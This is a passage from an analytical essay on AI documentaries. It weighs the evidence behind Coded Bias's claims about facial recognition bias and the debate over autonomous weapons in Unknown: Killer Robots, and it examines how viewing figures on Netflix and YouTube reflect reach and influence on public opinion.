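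Those mistakes are more common for some groups than for others. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* distinguishes two kinds of error. A system can fail to match two photographs of the same person, often because of poor lighting or a badly placed camera, or it can match photographs of two different people, which happens even with excellent pictures. The second kind, called a false match, varies far more between groups and is the kind that can get an innocent person arrested. The Federation of American Scientists found that, among the ten best systems in March 2025, false matches were about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as common for women as for men. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported that the gaps remained in September 2026.

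These ratios come from comparing photographs in pairs, as a passport gate does. In *Face Recognition*, the NIST scientist Grother (2026) gave an example of searches of a whole database in which East Asian women got a false match about once in 16 searches and Eastern European men about once in 1,300. Mislabelled photographs can inflate such figures, and the chief scientist of one face-recognition company told the Federation of American Scientists that the gap between racial groups in practice is closer to a factor of 1.5. That company has an obvious interest in the answer, but NIST's photographs also differ from the ones police use.

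Britain has tested the facial recognition software that its police use. Officers run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent evaluation. If the right person was in the database, the software returned that person more than 99% of the time. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives false positive rates of 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. The 5.5% figure is an average of 0.4% for black men and 9.9% for black women. At those rates, a thousand searches for people who are not in the database would produce about 99 false leads if they were black women and fewer than one if they were white. These results, published five years after Kantayya's film, are much better evidence for her case than the white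 mask.

### Replies to the film's case

The industry argues that buyers can choose facial recognition software that isn't biased. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* points out that NIST found "undetectable" differences in the most accurate systems, and named six suppliers whose search software showed no detectable gap in false positives. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks bias is built into the technology. But the same 2019 NIST study found that, across most of the software, false positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of ten to more than a hundred. Biometric Update reported that Buolamwini called the study "a comprehensive rebuttal" of vendors who said the problem was over. Both sides quoted the study accurately, since it covered both good and bad software, and nothing required police forces to buy the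 good software.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran members of Congress through Amazon's facial recognition software, which wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. A disproportionate number of the 28 were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default cutoff of 80% when the manual recommended 99% for police work, and that a mugshot collection with too many people of colour would itself produce such a pattern. The ACLU answered that a dangerous default is a fault in the product. British experience supports the ACLU, because users do not always want the strict setting. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to go back to the biased one.

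Others trust a human check to catch the errors. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a commentator who thought that requiring extra confirmation of each match "would probably do the trick". But by March 2026, false matches had led to at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, mostly of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded man and police steered the victim towards identifying him. Officers held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the suspect on the surveillance footage wasn't pregnant. People also struggle with the cases on which the software errs most. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that in November 2026 inspectors found that some British investigators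 did not know that a match is only a lead and isn't evidence.

The evidence supports Kantayya's demand for testing, but a law that required tests of the software alone would miss much of what goes wrong. Face recognition results also depend on the cutoff for a match, the photograph and the training of the person at the screen. The Home Office says it has bought a replacement that can run without significant differences between groups, but somebody still has to choose the settings that make this possible. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog.

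All 52 reviews of *Coded Bias* counted by Rotten Tomatoes were favourable, with an average score of 7.9 out of 10. Ashley Sosa of Video Librarian was less enthusiastic, giving it two and a half stars out of five, and noted that Kantayya keeps technical detail to a minimum. PBS's *Coded Bias* (2021) describes the discovery as software that "could not detect dark-skinned faces or classify women with accuracy". With so little technical detail, a viewer could easily miss that these are two separate failures and that a police search is a third task. Devika Girish, in the New York Times, highlighted the film's other argument, that face recognition would threaten people's liberty even if it worked perfectly. Better training data would protect Black women from false matches, but it would also make the street surveillance that Silkie Carlo campaigns against in the film more effective.

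### Drones, fighter jets and toxic molecules

In *Unknown: Killer Robots*, Sweet moves between cases rather than following a central investigator like Buolamwini. The cases differ a lot in what they can prove. Brandon Tseng's building-mapping drone is a persuasive example in favor of military AI because it spares soldiers a dangerous job. But the drone carries no weapon, so the example can't settle whether software should decide whom to kill.

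Sweet also covers AI fighter pilots, and the reviewer at Common Sense Media concluded from this that AI can "win any dogfight with any human easily". The best-known contest, in 2020, was much narrower. A program beat one experienced F-16 pilot in all five rounds, but in a simulator that gave it its opponent's exact position, which real sensors provide less reliably.

The most alarming case involves drug-discovery software. Sean Ekins runs a small company that uses machine learning to look for new drugs. A conference asked his team to give a talk on how somebody might misuse such software, so the team tried it on a computer. The program proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be toxic, including the nerve agent VX. Nobody on the team made any of them. Ready Steady Cut went much too far in concluding that anyone with this technology "could end humanity", because the predictions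 can be wrong and making a weapon takes much more than a list of molecules. Ekins did show that a tool built to find medicines can also search for poisons, and that his own field had hardly thought about this risk.

The team published the finding in 2022, and people still disagree about whether it should have. Publishing it warned chemists, software companies and governments of the danger, but it also let anyone with bad intentions know that the idea was worth trying. Common Sense Media's reviewer called this the kind of film everyone should see, but worried that it might give "bad actors new ideas". The sensible course is to report the result, which is enough to warn people, and hold back as much as possible of the method, which an imitator would need. A treaty on autonomous weapons would do nothing about this danger, because the people misusing the software would be choosing the victims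 themselves.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on who or what selects and attacks the target, so the definition classifies some weapons differently than the film's title suggests. The Reaper, a large American drone that an autopilot can fly for hours, doesn't count because a crew on the ground picks the target and fires the missile.

The Phalanx is a gun that navies have mounted on warships since about 1980 to shoot down incoming missiles. In automatic mode it searches the sky with radar, identifies threats and fires by itself. It fully meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, but few campaigners want to ban it, because it fires at missiles, close to the ship, while sailors stand by to switch it off. Governments therefore can't use the definition alone to decide what to prohibit. The harder question is which targets a weapon may choose,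 and where.

In Ukraine, operators have used partly autonomous drones, which lock on to a target the operator has chosen and complete the attack even if jamming cuts the radio link. Because a person selected the target, these drones don't meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, but they would if a software update let them look for another target. Israel's Harpy, which circles over an area and dives on enemy radars that it finds for itself, has met the definition for decades.

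### The military case and the case for a ban

The best military argument for autonomous weapons is speed. If a sailor had to approve every shot from the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, the approval would often come too late. The argument is much weaker for attacks on people, which commanders can usually plan in advance. Fast weapons on both sides could also trigger each other before anyone understood what was happening, much as trading programs did in the flash crash of 2010.

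Autonomy can also keep soldiers out of danger. Remote control already does much of that, but an autonomous drone can keep working when the enemy jams its signal, which the war in Ukraine has made a serious consideration. Opponents reply that governments may find it easier to start a war if fewer of their own soldiers will die in it. Supporters also argue that if China or Russia builds such weapons, the United States must have them too. Every country can say this about its rivals, and it is just as much a reason for all of them to accept a ban, provided they can check on one another. Checking is the main difficulty, because an inspector can count missiles but can't tell from the outside what a drone's software will do.

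Supporters of a ban, including Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, who appears in the film, object to letting any machine decide to kill a person. Many also doubt that software can tell a soldier from a civilian, or a fighter from someone trying to surrender. Ready Steady Cut faulted Sweet for barely mentioning data, and the omission matters most here. If British police software falsely flags a black woman, a careful investigator can still reject the bad lead, but nobody would have time to do that if a weapon made the same sort of error.

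The usual compromise is to keep a person in charge, but that person can trust the system when it is wrong, as happens in police stations. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, trusted the system and fired, killing both airmen. The International Committee of the Red Cross has made a more precise proposal, which would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and limit the rest. This is better than banning everything that meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, because it would not ban the Phalanx.

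Reviewers disagreed about where Sweet's sympathies lay. Ready Steady Cut thought he presented both sides well. Lucy Mangan of the Guardian, quoted in Broadcast's *You sense that its heart lies with the cool guys*, admired the film's "surefootedness" but suspected that it was more sympathetic to the people making the machines. Heaven of Horror found the 68-minute film too short and lacking in depth. Anita Singh of the Telegraph complained that it made this future feel "dully inevitable".

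Autonomous weapons may not be inevitable. In 1995, governments banned lasers designed to permanently blind soldiers, before any army had used them widely. The precedent is encouraging but limited, because blinding lasers were never as useful as autonomous drones promise to be. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the same treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In November 2025, 156 countries backed a UN resolution in favour of moving towards negotiations, while the United States and Russia voted against it. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had called for a binding treaty by 2026. The convention's expert group was asked only to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for a review conference in November 2026, and its mandate left open whether that agreement would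 be binding. Countries would still have to negotiate and ratify any treaty.

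## How many people watched, and whether it changed anything

Reach is how many people saw a film and how much of it they saw. Influence is a change in beliefs, behaviour or policy that would not have happened without the film. A film can have either without the other, though promoters often cite reach as proof of influence. Ten million people might half-watch a documentary and forget it, while thirty members of Congress who paid attention could change a law.

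### From a free weekend to YouTube

In April 2018, Elon Musk paid for anyone in the world to stream *Do You Trust This Computer?* free for the weekend after its Thursday premiere. The film was also showing at a cinema in Los Angeles. According to BroadwayWorld, Musk wanted a lot of people to see it, and after the weekend they would have to rent or buy it. The BroadwayWorld and GeekWire articles about the film appeared before the offer ended, so they couldn't include a final count of how many people used it.

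*Coded Bias* reached the public more slowly. PBS broadcast it in the series Independent Lens on 22 March 2021, more than a year after its festival premiere. PBS also streamed it at the same time, according to KPBS's *Independent Lens Coded Bias*. Netflix released it two weeks later, but only began publishing weekly viewing lists later that year and half-yearly reports in 2023, so neither covers the weeks when the film was new.

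*Unknown: Killer Robots* came out after Netflix had begun publishing weekly Top 10 lists. In its first week, in July 2023, it entered the English-language film chart at number ten with 2.7 million views, according to Netflix's *Top 10 Week of July 10*. The comedy at number one, *The Out-Laws*, had 28.6 million. Within the same series, *Cave of Bones* also opened better than *Killer Robots*, according to What's on Netflix's *Netflix Top 10 Report*, and *Cosmic Time Machine*, about a space telescope, had 5.2 million views in its first week, according to Advanced Television's *The Witcher Season 3 at Netflix #1*.

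*AlphaGo* came to Netflix on 1 January 2018, as Business Insider's *The documentary about Google DeepMind's 'AlphaGo' algorithm is now available on Netflix* (2018) reported, and later to YouTube. The film's distributor, ROCO Films, advertises a drama that unfolds before "over 280 million viewers worldwide", but that figure refers to the audience for the 2016 match, not the film.

*The Thinking Game* has by far the largest reported viewing figure. In late December 2025, Demis Hassabis announced that it had passed 200 million YouTube views in four weeks, or about seven million a day, in a post quoted by Benzinga's *Ivanka Trump Congratulates Google DeepMind CEO* (2025). By 17 February 2026 it had 301,913,693 views and 189,405 likes, according to the listing in a blog post by Marcus Chen (2026), an executive at a video-search company.

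### What a view measures

Netflix and YouTube define a view differently. Netflix divides the total time people spent watching a film by its length, as Netflix's *What We Watched* explains. Two people who each watch half of *Killer Robots* therefore count as one view, and so does a family of five watching it together. What's on Netflix's *Netflix’s UNTAMED Scores Big Opening* (2025) calls this figure a "complete viewings equivalent" and warns that it doesn't count people. *Killer Robots* is 68 minutes long, so the 2.7 million views in its best-documented week equal about 3.1 million hours. People watched 90 billion hours of Netflix in the second half of 2023, according to Netflix's *What We Watched the Second Half of 2023*, or roughly 3.5 billion a week, so the film accounted for about one in every 1,100 hours watched that week.

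A YouTube view at the time meant only that somebody had started the video and probably stayed for a short while. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and activist, led a hunger strike outside DeepMind in September 2025 and then made a film about it for about $13,500. According to figures he published, the film got 87,000 views and 2,600 hours of watch time, which is under two minutes per view. He had budgeted for 25 minutes of video. If the finished film ran that long, Netflix would have reported about 6,200 views, because it divides total hours watched by running time.

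| Film | Published views | Hours watched | Complete viewings equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Unknown: Killer Robots*, first week on Netflix | 2.7 million | about 3.1 million | 2.7 million |
| Trazzi's hunger strike film, YouTube | 87,000 | 2,600 | about 6,200 |
| *The Thinking Game*, YouTube, to February 2026 | 301.9 million | unknown | unknown |

The unknown values in the last row greatly affect the audience estimates. If viewers of *The Thinking Game* left as quickly as Trazzi's did, its 302 million views would be equivalent to about six million complete viewings. If they stayed for twenty minutes on average, the figure would be about 72 million. Either would be a big audience for a documentary about a research lab. Google, which owns the film and YouTube, can look up the real average.

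*The Thinking Game* had suspiciously few likes for its view count, about 6 per 10,000 views, while Trazzi's film had 900 likes, or about 103 per 10,000. One possible explanation is advertising. YouTube can play a video as an advertisement before or during another video, and these plays can add to the public view count, according to its help page *How engagement metrics are counted*. People waiting for another video are unlikely to press "like" on the advertisement. The film's view count was approaching 300 million by 19 January, when The Express Tribune wrote about it, and had barely passed that number four weeks later, as it might if an advertising campaign had ended.

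But none of this proves that Google advertised the film. YouTube may have recommended it heavily over the holidays and then stopped. People who watch on a television rarely press the like button, and an activist's film about his own hunger strike will attract supporters who do. Google's advertising records would be direct evidence, as would the traffic breakdown that YouTube gives every channel owner, which lists views from advertising separately.

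YouTube has since made its view counts even harder to interpret. From 24 August 2026 it counts a view from the first frame, so hovering over a thumbnail until the video starts to play is enough, according to YouTube (2026). It calls the old measure an "engaged view". The change applies only to later views, so it can't explain the film's 302 million, but that total won't be directly comparable with the count for a film released in 2027. Even the old rule was never fully public, as the technology commentator Lauren Weinstein (2026) complained in *Want inflated YouTube view counts?*. It wasn't stable either. *Digging deeper into YouTube's view count discrepancy*, by the video maker Jeff Geerling, describes how many channels lost counted views from August 2025 without a similar fall in revenue.

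### Did anyone change their mind?

Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise public awareness of extinction risk, ran one of the few studies that come close to addressing this question. She conducted ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants ranked the events that might cause human extinction within a century and estimated the chance that AI would cause it. They then read an article or watched a video about the risk and answered again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3% (Otto 2023, *Paper Summary*). Videos raised it by 4.8 points more than articles did. In the rankings, 40% of participants moved AI up or added it.

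A CNN clip featuring James Barrat, who wrote a book about AI and human extinction, seems to have been one of the more effective items. Barrat also appears in *Do You Trust This Computer?*, so the study tested something similar to a small part of Paine's film.

We can't learn much more than that from the study, because Georgiadis had no control group. People who give an estimate, watch a video about extinction and are immediately asked for the estimate again can guess what the researcher hopes to hear. A second group that watched an unrelated video, such as one about gardening, would have shown how much answers change anyway. The ranking result has a further weakness, because Georgiadis counted people who moved AI up but did not subtract those who moved it down. Some people would move it up by chance if they took the survey twice without watching a video. The rise in the average estimate does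 not have this problem.

She also did not ask anyone again a week or a year later. The Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted, which would leave a rise of three or four points, but that is a guess about this study. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and one reader of the summary objected that its American users are unusually liberal and educated. The participants also did not choose what they watched. People who choose a 78-minute film about the dangers of AI are probably worried already, so the film has less room to change their views. A follow-up, *AI X-risk in the News*, added questions about a moratorium on AI but again compared the same people before and after.

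Controlled experiments have had more mixed results. In *From Skynet to Siri*, Obozintsev (2018) gave university students one of four articles, which presented AI as progress, as a danger out of control, as both, or as neither. Students who read the article presenting it as both felt more positive emotions, but she detected no other effect on what they felt or thought about AI. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) describes a later experiment in which people who read about progress supported AI more than people who read about danger. Support was lowest among those who read about danger and also saw menacing pictures from science fiction. Paine similarly puts a clip from *The Terminator* among his experts' warnings.

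Brewer's team also surveyed the same national panel of Americans more than once during 2020. Following technology news predicted how a person's support for AI changed, while the link with watching science fiction depended on other habits. Repeated surveys are better evidence than a single poll, but people choose their own news, and those who follow technology closely may have changed their minds for other reasons.

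Films about extinction may not draw attention away from the harms in *Coded Bias*. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect of headlines on 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more to begin with. Reading a headline is very different from watching a feature film, but the result is a good reason to doubt that Paine's audience could worry more about extinction only by worrying less about immediate harms.

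Raising concern may also be easier than getting people to act on it. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, a master's student's study of 1,200 Americans, done at Oxford, concluded that fear and a credible message matter most for making people see a risk. Convincing people that regulation could work seemed even more important for winning their support for it. On that evidence, *Coded Bias*, which calls for a particular kind of law, is better designed to win political support than *Do You Trust This Computer?*, which frightens viewers and then proposes brain implants. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. This is compatible with Georgiadis's result, since someone can raise their estimate from 13% to 20% without acting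 on it.

Researchers can measure the effect of a real documentary if they find a comparison group. The economist Grant Jacobsen did this for *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 film about climate change, by looking at purchases of carbon offsets, which are payments to cut emissions somewhere else. In the two months after the film's release, purchases rose by about 50% in areas within ten miles of a cinema showing it, relative to areas further away. He found little sign that the same people bought offsets again a year later. The Center for Media & Social Impact instead surveyed more than 350 people who had attended screenings of the documentary *unseen*. Such a survey can show what an audience thought of a film, but it leaves out everyone who did not attend. A Netflix film is harder to study by Jacobsen's method because Netflix releases it everywhere on the same day.

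National polls can't show whether the documentaries changed people's minds. The share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. *Killer Robots* came out that July, but a 14-point rise represents about 36 million adults. Even if the film had drawn ten times its first week's views, and every view had turned a hopeful American into a worried one, it would not account for the rise. ChatGPT had also come out in November 2022, and the news was full of it. Polls in 2026 still found more worry than enthusiasm, after a winter in which YouTube had counted 300 million views of a film that flatters an AI company. By then people had also used AI at work and read about layoffs, and polls can't separate the effects of those experiences from the effect of a documentary.

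### The *Coded Bias* campaign

Kantayya did more than any of the other directors to turn viewers into activists. Her impact campaign (the screenings, teaching materials and lobbying organised around the film) began with a screening for more than a hundred grassroots organisations. Kantayya recounts in *Beyond Resilience* that her team then asked these groups to host their own screenings, and that it included their campaigns in an "Activist Toolkit" for viewers who wanted to know what to do. She also worked with British lawyers to draft a "Universal Declaration of Data Rights as Human Rights", based partly on European data protection law. Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, asked supporters to host screenings and share their own stories of harm, and used the film to promote its push for a federal law on facial recognition.

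Most of the results Kantayya lists are activities. The declaration had just over 800 signatures in the spring of 2021, which is very few for a film on Netflix worldwide, although some came from large organisations such as Amnesty International. When she wrote, her team was still planning screenings for the Congressional Black Caucus and for all the Democrats in Congress, which could have mattered more than any petition. In the press release from ITVS (2021), the organisation behind Independent Lens, she expressed a more modest hope that awareness would grow and more people would speak up to hold companies accountable.

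The dates rule out most of the larger victories that supporters might credit to the film, such as the congressional hearings on facial recognition and the decisions by three big companies to stop selling the technology to the police.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2018 | Buolamwini and Gebru publish *Gender Shades* |
| May 2019 | San Francisco bans its own agencies from using facial recognition; Buolamwini testifies before Congress |
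| January 2020 | *Coded Bias* premieres at Sundance |
| May 2020 | A Minneapolis police officer murders George Floyd, and protests spread across the country |
| June 2020 | IBM leaves the general facial recognition business; Amazon and Microsoft pause sales to police |
| March and April 2021 | PBS and then Netflix release *Coded Bias* |
| May 2021 | Kantayya launches the declaration's social media campaign; Amazon extends its pause indefinitely |

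Buolamwini's testimony appears in the film, according to World Channel's synopsis, so the film can't have caused it. The companies acted after the Sundance premiere, so the film could have influenced them, but only festival audiences had seen it by then. All three announcements came within three weeks of Floyd's murder, and IBM's chief executive made his in a letter to Congress about racial justice. *Gender Shades* had also embarrassed IBM and Microsoft two years earlier. The research and the protests are much better explanations for the announcements than the film.

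Amazon's extension of its pause is the most plausible effect of *Coded Bias*, since it came six weeks after the Netflix launch. But the original pause was for one year and was about to run out, so Amazon would have had to decide that spring whether to extend it even without the film. The campaign did not achieve its main goal. Members of Congress reintroduced a bill in June 2021 to stop federal agencies from using facial recognition, but it failed to pass, as it had the year before. The film may still have had an effect, for example by changing a local official's vote on a city ordinance, but showing that would require interviewing the official.

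Trazzi makes a bolder claim for his film about the hunger strike. About two weeks after he published it, Hassabis said he would pause AI development if everyone else did too. Trazzi had received many comments about the film from friends at DeepMind, so he assumes that people inside the company watched it and that it put pressure on Hassabis, or at least led a journalist to ask him about a pause.

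The film came out before Hassabis made his statement, and it could have influenced him despite its tiny audience, because one viewer would have been enough. But the comments show only that some DeepMind employees saw the film. The strikers had already demanded a pause from Hassabis months earlier, and a journalist could have got the question from coverage of the strike in *The Verge*, *The Telegraph* or *Le Monde*. The claim would be much stronger with evidence that Hassabis had refused to say such a thing before the film, or with the journalist's account of where the question came from. Hassabis also committed to very little, since a promise to pause if everyone else does requires nothing until everyone else agrees.
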